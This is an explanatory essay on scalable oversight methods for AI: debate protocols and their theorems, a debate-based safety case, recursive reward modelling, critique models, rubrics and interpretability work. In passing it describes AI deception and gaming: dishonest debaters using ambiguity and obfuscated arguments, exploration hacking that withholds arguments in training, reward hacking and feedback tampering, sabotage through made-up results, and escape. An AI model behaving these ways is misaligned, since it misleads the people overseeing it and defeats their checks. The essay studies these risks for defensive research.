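Debate is more likely to lead to the truth when each fact is independent evidence that adds to one side's case or the other's, like separate people's answers to a survey. Both debaters then present their strongest evidence, and speaking order makes no difference. This suggests that developers could check a debate by swapping who speaks last, even if they don't know the right answers. If the swap changes the results a great deal, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth.

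The model makes debate harder than it really is, because its debaters can't make a general claim, such as "all six safeguards are present", and challenge the opponent to name one that is missing. If they could, the bank's question would take a single round. Kovařík and Carey recognise this and think that such commitments are probably critical to debate's success. The model also assumes a judge who never misunderstands anything, which makes debate easier than it would be in practice.

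### Ambiguity and cross-examination

Tests with human debaters soon showed how much language adds to the difficulty. In late 2019, a team at OpenAI had people argue for right and wrong answers to tricky physics questions. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup* that the dishonest debater often escaped by being vague. In a debate about a melting iceberg with an air bubble inside, "the iceberg" could mean the ice with the air or the ice alone, and the dishonest debater used whichever meaning suited the challenge.

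The same trick works with primes. There are four primes up to 10 (2, 3, 5 and 7), but a liar says there are five, with three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If someone questions the two, the liar names 5 and 7, but if someone objects that this counts 5 twice, the liar replies that "between" excludes 5.

The team's remedy was *cross-examination*. The honest debater may question copies of the opponent saved earlier in the debate, which have no access to anything said since. For example, she can ask whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If the copies always give the same answer, she knows which of the liar's claims to attack. If they disagree, she shows the judge the contradiction.

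In theory, cross-examination extends what debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems in which a "yes" answer has a proof that may be exponentially long. This result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Software debaters are easy to copy, but the human trials had to approximate copying, for example by going back and replaying part of the debate. Barnes and colleagues also suspected that the game with cross-examination has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither side would want to change. That could make training unstable, because a debater gains by being unpredictable to the opponent's copies while staying consistent with its own.

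### A thousand steps and one hidden flaw

Cross-examination reveals what a debater means, but it does not help when neither debater knows where the mistake is. Elizabeth Barnes had this problem when she argued both sides of a question about water squirting from two pipes. Her dishonest side had an argument from the Bernoulli principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed. She was fairly sure the argument was wrong, because it implied that someone could build a perpetual motion machine, but she could not find the flaw.

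In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that, as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an argument of this kind for every physics question they had been studying. They called these *obfuscated arguments* and showed how to construct them in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks another claim, A, that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both A and "if A, then F". Since F is false, exactly one of the two assertions is false, but nobody knows which. The debater then defends each assertion by splitting it in the same way.

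After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 steps, and exactly one is false. Suppose each step would take a long dispute to settle, so nobody can check them all. Bob knows that F is false, but as far as he can tell, any given step has only about a one in a thousand chance of being the false one. If he picks a step at random, it holds up 99.9% of the time, and Alice wins under the rules.

Judges can't simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones can be just as long. If Alice is now defending a true claim with 1,000 sound steps, a dishonest Bob can say that there must be a mistake somewhere but that he can't say where. The judge then sees the same thing as before. Her confidence in the steps doesn't help much either, because if she is 99.9% sure of each of 1,000 independent steps, she should be only about 37% sure that they are all right.

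A debater can be certain that an argument has a flaw without being able to find it. A quick test shows that RSA-2048, a number over 600 digits long, is not prime, but no known method could find its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater can claim that it has no factor below some number X and none above it. An honest opponent who always knew which claim to challenge could break a widely used form of encryption. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool anyone in practice, because a judge could learn that the quick test is much easier to verify than the search for factors. They found the physics arguments much harder to tell from honest ones.

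Judges can't identify an obfuscated argument just by showing that it isn't the debater's real reason for holding the view, because honest debaters also have to argue from reasons that were not their own. Barnes and Christiano point out that an expert may have reached the answer by a shortcut learned from experience, which a layperson has no grounds to trust, so the expert must build a longer argument out of simpler parts. Experts can be justifiably 90% sure of many things that they could not prove to a layperson with 90% confidence. So even when an honest system wins a debate, its argument may be sound without accurately describing how the system reached its answer.

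This removes much of what the 2018 theorem seemed to offer, and Barnes and Christiano saw no fix at the time. They concluded that if the debaters have limited computing power, we can trust only conclusions in the class MA. MA is roughly NP with a checker that can also make random choices, so someone must be able to write down the whole proof.

### Writing everything down

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, accept that limit and try to save the judge's time. Alice writes out her full reasoning in steps that a person could check. Bob points to one step he says is wrong, and a person judges that step. The reasoning can run to a thousand steps because Bob can test every one and find the flaw.

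They prove that the honest debater needs only polynomial time to win, even if the liar has unlimited time. In the basic version, if a calculation takes T steps, the honest debater's work grows in proportion to T log T, which is not much more than doing the calculation once. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the calculation is, so for a contract of several thousand pages, a person would read a small, fixed number of sentences. They extend the result to human judges whose answers vary at random, in which case the honest debater wins with high probability instead of always. They had a computer check the proof of this version.

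Debate works only if Alice can write out the reasoning in a form that careful people could check, given enough time. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains why she may not be able to. A system can reach an answer through a short chain of reasoning that only another AI system could follow, while the version a person could follow is too long for any system to produce.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. In ordinary debate, an AI reviewer might claim that a function returns the wrong value, and the argument might narrow to which version of a software library the company has installed, which a person can look up. Doubly-efficient debate would instead require the programming system to document every piece of its code in enough detail to answer every plausible objection in advance. For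 the bank's several hundred thousand lines, that would mean a great deal of writing to settle one disputed fact.

### Betting on the flaw without finding it

*Prover-estimator debate* brings back the step-by-step narrowing but changes Bob's job from finding the flaw to estimating how likely each of Alice's claims is to be true. Alice has to show that his estimates are wrong.

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question. Bob, the estimator, gives his own probability that the answer is yes.
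2. Alice offers a few smaller claims that together support her answer.
3. Bob gives probabilities for those claims.
4. Alice picks one claim to pursue and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They break that claim down in the same way, and continue until they reach one that a person can judge.

Alice gains points when she correctly names the direction of Bob's error and loses points when she gets it wrong, with larger errors changing the number of points at stake. Bob's error is measured by comparing his probability for a claim with his probabilities for the smaller claims beneath it, except in the last round, which uses a human verdict. The stakes rise each round, so an honest Alice can recover early losses to a dishonest Bob once the dispute reaches a person.

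Suppose the thousand-step argument is arranged as ten claims, each resting on ten more, which each rest on another ten. Bob knows that one step is false but not which, so he gives each of the first ten claims a 90% chance of being true. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either. If she picks a claim at random and says that 90% is too low, she is right nine times out of ten and gains 0.1 each time, but she loses 0.9 the tenth time, so on average she gains nothing. Bob's probabilities are 99% one level down and 99.9% below that, which leaves her even less room to dispute them. Bob can still maintain that the conclusion is false, because he is sure that one of the ten claims is false.

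According to the theorem, for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who can hold her average score down to what her correct answers earn, plus a small margin. Bob needs more computing power than Alice. The factor is modest if she makes only a few claims at a time, but it rises steeply with the number of claims. One part of the formula is 2 to the power of three times that number, which is more than a billion for ten claims. The theorem shows only that such a Bob exists, so training would still have to produce him.

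To win, an honest Alice must know the answer to every smaller claim, and her argument must be *stable*, which means that small doubts about the parts add up to only a small doubt about the whole. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of published studies support. If there are 60 studies, 40 support the drug, and ten of those would have to be wrong for it to lose its majority. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority has at most a 4% chance of being wrong, even if the errors tend to occur together. But a chain of 60 deductions, each with a 1% chance of error, has up to a 60% chance of failing.

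Long chains are therefore a problem for the new protocol too. If Alice is honest but cannot find a stable argument, Bob can give her claims low probabilities, and she loses even though she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this for the sake of safety, because the protocol cannot distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. The tradeoff seems reasonable where people combine many uncertain observations, as in medicine or law, but it is a serious drawback for an engineer's diagnosis that depends on every link in a chain of causes.

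If both conditions hold on nearly all questions, and training reaches an equilibrium of the game, Alice answers correctly with a probability above 1 − 5ε, where ε is an error allowance that the designers choose. The designers are supposed to use her average score to tell whether training has worked, but the score that the theorem guarantees her can be tiny. With the drug example's level of stability, it is 1/256 for three levels of claims and less than one in four million for ten, so the designers might need an enormous number of debates to measure it.

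The theory is also still changing. The first version of the 2025 paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by how it defined stability. Three researchers found and corrected the error and joined the paper as authors. The revised version is dated July 2026.

### What a developer would have to show

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, work out what else would have to be true before anyone relied on such a method. They wrote it at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. The use they chose is AI research inside an AI company, by a system somewhat better at it than people. They want to rule out sabotage, such as made-up results. The developer would have to defend four claims:

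1. Training has brought the system close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. A system that plays this well makes mistakes in no more than a small, known share of cases.
3. The share stays below a set limit while the system is in use, because the developer keeps putting its answers to debate and retraining it.
4. Mistakes at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm.

The first claim could fail through *exploration hacking*, in which a system avoids certain winning arguments during training, so it is never rewarded for them and never learns to use them. If Bob held back the objections that would expose Alice, the scores might appear stable even though the debates missed her worst answers. Buhl and colleagues say they do not know how to rule this out, but they list several ideas, such as continuing to train Bob alone and checking whether Alice's score drops. In 2018, Irving and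 colleagues raised a related worry that two honest debaters might forget how to expose lies, and one could then start lying again and win.

The second claim requires a game that doesn't reward obfuscated arguments. The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate for this, but it was published before that protocol's theorem was corrected.

For the last two claims, Buhl and colleagues restrict the setting heavily. The research system works in a data centre with no outside connection for perhaps 12 hours at a time and sends back something like a research paper. Then the developer resets the data centre. A 1% error rate would be acceptable to a company if each bad answer wasted an afternoon, but far too high if a single one could let the system escape. The sketch therefore covers only work in which a few mistakes do little damage, and even there Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet use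 it to make a strong argument for safety.

They also have to assume that people usually judge correctly at the end of a debate. None of the proofs supports that assumption. They treat human judgement as a device that answers questions, and at best show that debate leads to the conclusion people would have reached by judging every step themselves. A well-designed debate can still end in the wrong answer if people would have misjudged the steps or if a debater can manipulate them. Partly for this reason, the sketch excludes questions that call for value judgements and covers only technical ones, where its authors expect human errors to be less systematic.

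## How recursive reward modelling is meant to work

The safety case based on debate covers only technical questions, but people also want AI systems to do work that has no single right answer, such as writing a novel. A person can still say which of two attempts she prefers. Recursive reward modelling builds on such comparisons and trains AI systems to help when the attempts are too long or technical for a person to compare alone. Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed it in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), when most of them, including Leike, worked at DeepMind.

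### From comparisons to a score

A reward model gives every response a score, r. From the difference between two scores, it predicts the chance that a rater will prefer response a to response b:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of r(a) − r(b). If the scores are equal, the predicted chance is 50%. It rises to 73% if a scores one point higher than b, 88% if a scores two points higher and 95% if a scores three points higher.

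This is the Bradley–Terry model of preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, derives it by assuming that each item has a hidden strength p, and that a beats b with probability p(a) / (p(a) + p(b)). An item three times as strong as its rival wins three times out of four. Writing each strength as e^r gives the formula above, in which an item three times as strong has a lead of about 1.1 points.

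Developers fit the scores by collecting many comparisons and adjusting the reward model to maximise the probability it gives to the raters' choices. Suppose a rater preferred a, but the model scores b one point higher. The model then gives her choice a probability of only 27%, so training raises r(a) and lowers r(b). Raters also make mistakes, even on easy pairs. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), in which people compared short video clips of a system's behaviour, allows for this by assuming a fixed chance of error, however far apart the scores are.

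A reward model's score is meaningful only relative to other scores, because the model predicts raters' preferences from the differences between them. Adding 100 to every score would not change its predictions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends testing a reward model on comparisons not used in its training, and on the behaviour it leads to, instead of treating its score as a measure of value. Raters would probably prefer an explanation that scores higher than its rivals, but all of the explanations may be false.

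Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the system to produce responses that score highly. The person judges only results, so she doesn't need to know how to achieve them, and the system may find a method she would never have thought of. It may also learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Leike and colleagues reproduce a result from an Atari experiment in which researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new system against it. The reward model's scores went up while the real game score collapsed. If people keep comparing new behaviour during training, they have a chance to correct such mistakes.

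### Helpers for the next round

Some results are too hard for a person to judge at all. Leike and colleagues mention machine code, corporate networks and folded proteins. They propose to train a series of systems, A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on:

1. People compare A₁'s attempts at a task they can judge unaided, and their choices train A₁.
2. A₁ helps people compare A₂'s attempts at a harder task, and those choices train A₂.
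3. A₂ helps people compare A₃'s attempts, and the process continues.

A helper might summarise a large amount of data, look up background information, interpret the new system's internals or solve part of the problem. At the bank, it could list every check that the old payment program made and the new one omits.

In the main example, the new system writes fantasy novels. Reading every attempt would take a person far too long, so a helper does four jobs. The table adds how a person could check each job and what she would still have to decide.

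| The helper's job | How a person could check the helper | What the person still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the plot | Read one chapter and compare it with its summary | Whether the story is any good |
| Check spelling and grammar | Look at some of the errors it marked | Whether an odd spelling is deliberate |
| Summarise how the characters develop | Read the scenes behind one of its claims | Whether the changes are believable |
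| Assess the flow of the prose | Read a few pages | How much style should count against plot |

The person's comparisons train both systems. She might train the helper by comparing two summaries of the same chapter, then train the author by using the helper's reports on two novels to pick the better one. Most educated people could do the helper's jobs, though few could write a novel.

The checks have to cover everything that matters. Leike and colleagues warn that if the checks leave something out, training can push it in any direction. For example, none of the four jobs would reveal that a novel copies an existing book, so a system that learned to copy good novels would get four favourable reports. Leike and colleagues suggest that one system propose the list of checks and another point out what is missing. That would help, but the person would then depend on the second system to notice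 anything missing.

Leike and colleagues compare recursive reward modelling to a company in which each manager evaluates only the people who report to her. With each round, the human evaluator leaves more of the detailed evaluation to systems she has come to trust.

### What has to be true

Recursive reward modelling assumes that a reward model can learn what people intend accurately enough, and that for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. The helper's task also has to be simpler and narrower than the task it helps to evaluate, or each round would be as hard as the next.

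Leike and colleagues recognise that evaluating an answer is not always easier than producing it. Checking a yes-or-no answer can take as much work as finding it. They argue that evaluation becomes easier again if the user also asks for an explanation, because an explanation is typically easier to evaluate than to produce. This is true of a proof, but much less clearly true of an explanation of why an AI system did something, because raters generally can't tell whether it is faithful.

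They list five difficulties:

- **Amount of feedback.** People may not be able to afford enough comparisons to teach the reward model what they want.
- **Unfamiliar situations.** A reward model may give poor scores to behaviour unlike anything in its training data.
- **Reward hacking.** The system may exploit mistakes in the reward model, or interfere with the code or the human feedback behind it.
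- **Unacceptable outcomes.** Some mistakes are so costly that the system has to learn to avoid them without ever making them.
- **The gap between reward and result.** Even with a correct reward model, training may fail to produce the behaviour that would score best.

Leike and colleagues call the exploitation of a faulty reward model "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling". Helpers could reduce it by searching for behaviour that scores well but that people would reject. The researchers propose all of this as a research direction, with no guarantee of success, and leave aside whose intentions a system should follow when people disagree.

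### How errors build up

Leike and colleagues leave open whether one helper's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the next. This matters because even small error rates can add up across levels. Suppose an evaluation is right only if four levels of help are all right, and each level is right 95% of the time, independently of the others. All four are then right about 81% of the time (0.95⁴).

| Each level is right | All of 4 levels are right | All of 10 levels are right |
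|---|---|---|
| 99% | 96% | 90% |
| 95% | 81% | 60% |
| 90% | 66% | 35% |

The true figure would be lower if mistakes spread up the chain, because a helper trained on bad evaluations would make more mistakes of its own. If accuracy fell from 95% at the bottom to 90%, 85% and 80% above it, all four levels would be right only 58% of the time. The figure would be higher if higher levels caught mistakes from below. Repairing half of each level's mistakes, for example, would raise it from 81% to 90%. Some mistakes also do no harm. For example, missing a spelling error rarely changes the verdict on which of two novels is better.

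Whether the levels fail independently has a limited effect on this number. If each level is right 95% of the time, the chance that all four are right is at least 80%, and it reaches 95% if they all fail on the same cases. But those shared failures are the hardest to notice, because all four levels support the wrong verdict. Levels that fail separately may contradict one another, which gives the person a reason to look more closely.

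More levels can also make each step easier, because each helper then has to judge a system only slightly more capable than itself. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels and colleagues study this trade-off in a setup where trusted weak systems help align stronger ones, which then help align even stronger ones. They multiply together the overseer's chances of success at each step and look for the number of steps that gives the largest product.

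An invented example shows why there can be a best number of steps. In chess ratings, a player who is 200 points ahead wins about 76% of the time. Suppose the final system is 600 points stronger than the first overseer, and the overseer has a 400-point advantage at each step because overseeing is easier than evading oversight. A single step succeeds 24% of the time. Two steps of 300 points both succeed 41% of the time. Three steps of 200 points all succeed 44% of the time, which is the best result but still less than half. With four steps the figure falls to 43%, because the added chance of failure from another step outweighs the benefit of smaller gaps.

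Engels and colleagues also tested four oversight games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate had the highest success rate at a fixed difference in strength between the overseer and the system it oversaw, but success rates fell in every game as the overseen system grew stronger.

### Summaries of summaries

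In an early large-scale test of the idea, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole books. A program cut each book into about 200 short sections, and the model summarised each one. It then summarised groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary was left. Most books took four levels of summaries. People wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts, and the researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model.

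The method saved people a lot of time. A person took over 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it, more than 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks took. Wu and colleagues regard their approach as a form of recursive reward modelling if the lower summaries are meant to help a person judge the higher ones.

The final test used the 40 most popular books of 2020, which the model had not seen. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's summaries from 1 to 7. The best model got a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for more than 15%, but on average people's summaries were much better. The model's summaries often read like lists of events.

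Summaries of whole books got lower ratings than summaries at any single level, which Wu and colleagues attributed to mistakes accumulating from one level to the next. Training on all the levels worked no better than training on only the first section summaries and the summary that combined them. One possible reason is that people agreed less about which summary was better when the summaries they worked from were less coherent.

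A mistake in a summary of *Pride and Prejudice* shows how this happens. The model was given a passage in which someone asks for the heroine's hand, and it wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. The rest of the chapter, which the model was not given, makes clear that he wants a dance. A rater at the next level would not have caught the mistake. Wu and colleagues told raters to judge each summary only against the text the model had received, which above the lowest level consisted of other summaries, so a summary that repeated the mistake would have counted as accurate.

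Wu and colleagues think it might have helped to let raters consult the book. A person with all the summaries can trace an isolated claim back to the original passage, but she first has to suspect that the claim is wrong. Tracing also doesn't help with a theme that builds up through many small details, each too minor for any summary to mention. An explanation of a large program could likewise miss a danger that comes from many small changes together.

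### Critics that help people find flaws

In another OpenAI study, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to write short summaries of one aspect of a text and to help evaluators by pointing out flaws in such summaries. In one example, a summary gave the setting of a story as a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the kingdom was in a video game.

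People then looked for flaws in summaries written by the model, honest summaries written by people, and summaries in which people had deliberately hidden a flaw. Those shown up to eight of the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than those who worked alone. They found the deliberately hidden flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those who worked alone.

The extra criticisms could have been false ones that people accepted too easily. To check, Saunders and colleagues asked the people who had written the misleading summaries to judge each criticism. They considered 71% valid when the critic had helped and 73% when it had not, so the help produced more criticisms of about the same quality. The help also lowered people's average rating of the model's summaries from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

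The study also measured whether the model could explain the flaws it detected. For each question, Saunders and colleagues had the model write two answers, then chose between them in two ways. The first used the model's estimate of whether each answer had a flaw. In the second, the model named a flaw in each answer and a person judged how serious it was. On the summaries, the first method picked better answers than the second, and the difference did not shrink in larger models. Saunders and colleagues conclude that the models may have relevant knowledge that they cannot or do not put into words.

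This is not good evidence that the model was hiding anything. It may, for example, have recognised a careless writer's style and guessed that the summary had a flaw without locating one. The results also varied by task, with the model's estimates doing better than its criticisms on logic puzzles but worse on addition and reading comprehension. Even so, the finding is a problem for any method in which AI systems have to explain flaws to people, because people see only what the AI can put into words. An unexplained warning that something is wrong could still help them decide where to look.

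People could do the task alone in about ten minutes, and the model learned only from human examples, so training never rewarded it for winning raters' approval. Saunders and colleagues named two possible next steps, using the assisted judgements to train a better summariser and training critics of the critics, but did neither.

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) argues that a critique of a critique is easier to produce than the critique itself, and reports support for this from experiments with people and with AI systems. If this is true in general, people could judge an argument about a criticism even when they can't judge the original work. An obfuscated argument would be a hard case, because nobody at any level of critique can find the flaw.

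### How it differs from debate and amplification

Whereas debate rewards each system for beating the other, recursive reward modelling rewards a helper according to how much a person thinks it helped. This suits open-ended work because the helper can report both strengths and weaknesses instead of arguing for one side. But if people prefer reassuring reports, the helper learns to reassure them, and no opponent is rewarded for exposing this. Developers could combine the two methods, since Leike and colleagues allow for helpers that are copies of the new system and play against it.

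Leike and colleagues also ask whether people can judge debates accurately when the debaters are more skilled than the judges at persuasion and deception. The same question applies to helpers, because a person who can't read the novel has to rely mostly on the helpers' reports.

*Iterated amplification* is the more general idea behind recursive reward modelling. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei have a person answer a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and giving those to copies of a model. In an example from Leike and colleagues, a person estimating how many pineapples there are in Denmark might ask how many people live there, how many pineapples each eats in a year and how long shops store them. The model then learns to give the combined answer by itself. With the improved model, the person can answer harder questions,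 and the model learns from those answers too. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes this as training a model M to imitate Amp(M), a person who answers questions with M's help.

In amplification as Christiano and colleagues tested it, the system learns to imitate the answer that the person and her helpers put together. Recursive reward modelling lets the system reach a result by any method, and it learns from how the person and her helpers judge that result. Leike and colleagues think that imitating expert reasoning may produce systems that are easier to understand and trust but may not perform as well.

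Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest route through a small network. Their system learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written program did the splitting, so the test doesn't show that people can split up real problems.

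Amplification doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation either. The trained model may solve a problem differently from the person who split it into smaller questions. Her questions explain how the training answer came about, but the model may have learned a shortcut she never considered.

### What current training takes from the idea

Developers widely use AI evaluators in training in 2025 and 2026, but in a simpler way than Leike and colleagues proposed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* says developers often train models on either human feedback or AI feedback, in which a model does the rater's job. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* gives the example of Constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which people write principles and a model uses them to give feedback, so people don't have to judge continuously.

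A more detailed version uses a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for a particular request. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats an automatic check of whether an answer is correct as a rubric with one criterion. With more criteria, developers can reward work that no program can simply mark right or wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that researchers now use rubrics for training as well as evaluation.

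Rubrics can also improve training where a correct answer exists. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes mathematical rubrics that penalise faulty reasoning even when the final answer is right. Process reward models serve a similar purpose by scoring each step of the working. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* finds that most of the evidence for them comes from mathematics and code, and considers it too early to rank them against debate and recursive reward modelling for AI agents in real use.

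These methods share the idea of splitting a judgement into smaller ones, but they mostly leave out the recursion. In the 2018 proposal, people train each helper on work they can judge, then use it to judge the next system themselves. With AI feedback or a rubric, a model usually gives the verdict, and people choose the principles or criteria beforehand. In some cases even the criteria come from elsewhere, such as web pages in one method the survey describes. This is much cheaper, but people no longer see the work alongside a helper's criticisms, so they have fewer chances to notice that the evaluator is wrong.

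Better evaluators don't remove this risk. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) proposes a way to make AI evaluators more reliable, but warns that stronger ones may reinforce the biases and omissions in their training data. It also says they should not replace expert human review in safety-critical work. At the bank, a rubric that left out duplicate payments would fail to catch the missing check, just as the tests did.

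## The case that people can go on checking AI reasoning themselves

Debate and recursive reward modelling both use AI to help people judge work. Some researchers hope people can manage with less of this help, and try to read a model's reasoning from its internals or make what the model knows understandable to people. Others doubt that people need the reasoning at all when a test or proof can show that the result is right.

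### Tracing a model's computation

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer. A single number in these lists rarely corresponds to anything a person would recognise. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method called *circuit tracing*, which looks for more recognisable parts:

1. The researchers train a second network to imitate parts of the model. It has millions of units called *features*, and only a few are active at a time.
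2. They read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give the feature a label, such as "Texas".
3. For one prompt, they calculate how much each active feature contributed to the others and to the next word, and draw the strongest links as a graph.
4. They suppress or swap features in the original model and see whether its answer changes as the graph predicts.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. They gave it an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered Austin. In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which helped to produce "Austin", though there was also a more direct link from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model answered Sacramento,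 which is good evidence that it identified the state as a step towards naming the capital. In another case, the model added 36 and 59 by estimating the total along one path and finding its last digit along another, but it described using the carrying method that children learn at school.

Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts, and even their successful graphs leave out much of the computation, so this doesn't mean they can explain a quarter of the model's behaviour. They also treat as given which earlier words the model drew on, so the graphs can't show why it drew on those. Anthropic estimates that a person needs a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words. At three hours each, one researcher would need about a year and a half to study 1,000 answers, and would end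 up with about 250 satisfying explanations. AI systems can do some of this work, but then someone has to check what they produce.

The bank's question is much larger than any of these. The first system removed the duplicate check at some point while rewriting several hundred thousand lines, and people using a method that takes hours for one sentence are unlikely to find out why.

A graph can also look right on one prompt and fail on the next. People label a feature after reading examples, but it may respond to something else in texts they haven't read. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) gives some idea of how often this happens. The researchers looked for directions in the internal activity of AlphaZero, a chess program, that represent known chess concepts. They found each direction using 80% of their examples and tested it on the other 20%. In the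 layer they used most, directions for particular pieces held on 99% of the new examples, but directions for concepts from another chess program, Stockfish, held on only 76%. They also cite earlier work in which different sets of examples led to inconsistent conclusions.

Testing explanations on new cases at least shows which ones to trust. When Schut and colleagues strengthened a concept's direction inside AlphaZero, the program got better at puzzles that called for that concept. It improved most with the directions that had done best on new examples.

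### Looking inside a model and inside an official

Even a partial view of a model's internals may be more than anyone can get of a human expert's. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) builds a legal argument on this difference. American judges have long had to review expert agencies' decisions that were too technical for them to follow. During the deliberations over *Chevron*, a case about air pollution, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Courts mostly check that an agency kept a record and gave reasons, and the paperwork has grown. In Caputo's example, a recent change to one number in the national limit for fine particles in the air took three years and a 200-page preamble, and drew 700,000 comments.

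Caputo thinks the paperwork exists largely because nobody can observe an official's thinking. When an examiner rejects a disability claim, no one can verify that the reasons she gives are the ones that moved her, and she may not know herself. The record is therefore a way to hold her to account for what she says she did. Researchers might be able to see whether an AI system considered an alternative proposed by a member of the public, or whether its activity matched a pattern associated with deception. If such methods became reliable, courts could require less paperwork and review more of the substance. Caputo calls this speculative and concedes that current techniques give limited insight into large models.

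He is right about the difference in access. Researchers can run a model on the same claim a thousand times, changing one fact each time, whereas an examiner would remember the first attempt. But a judge can't read a pattern of activations, so she would need an expert to explain it. Caputo expects courts to verify that someone carried out a suitable analysis and that technical reviewers examined it, much as they do with scientific evidence now. Courts would then be checking procedure, and the judge would still rely on the expert's explanation. That explanation would be better if the expert had tested it by changing the model's internals, as in the Dallas case.

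Caputo also says his proposal will fail unless the resources needed for oversight grow more slowly than the complexity of what people oversee. He expects this to hold for AI because checking something generally takes less effort than producing it and because agencies can reuse an audit across many cases. If the resources needed for audits rise in step with the complexity of the models, he says, the documents he wants agencies to keep will just be one more layer of paperwork. Circuit tracing doesn't meet the condition yet, since it takes hours to explain an answer the model produced in seconds.

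### What four grandmasters learned

If researchers find a concept inside a model that no person has, they then have to teach it to someone. Chess offers some reason for optimism. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that researchers could read many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's network, even though the program was trained without any human games. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that people did not already have.

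Schut and colleagues started with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, preferred different moves. Before it moves, the program searches through possible continuations and picks one. They looked for directions in its internal activity along which activity was higher at every step of the chosen continuation than in the rejected ones, or lower if the plan was to avoid something, and treated each direction as a candidate concept.

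The researchers then filtered the candidates twice. First they tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right moves in positions where the concept applied, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. Then they removed 27.1% of the rest because those concepts were no more distinctive of AlphaZero's games than of human games. At these rates, about 17 of every 1,000 candidates survive.

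The pupils were four of the world's best players, Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They first solved the puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's own calculations for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues give the scores as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

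| Grandmaster | Puzzles in each test | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0 (0%) | 5 (42%) |
| 2 | 12 | 4 (33%) | 7 (58%) |
| 3 | 12 | 3 (25%) | 5 (42%) |
| 4 | 16 | 6 (38%) | 7 (44%) |

Together the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles in the first round and 24 of 52 new ones later. In one puzzle from the first round, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first sent the bishop further up the board, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn at it, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened the shelter around Black's king, which let White sacrifice the queen a few moves later. The grandmaster missed AlphaZero's plan in all four of the first-round puzzles on this concept but found it in two of the four new ones.

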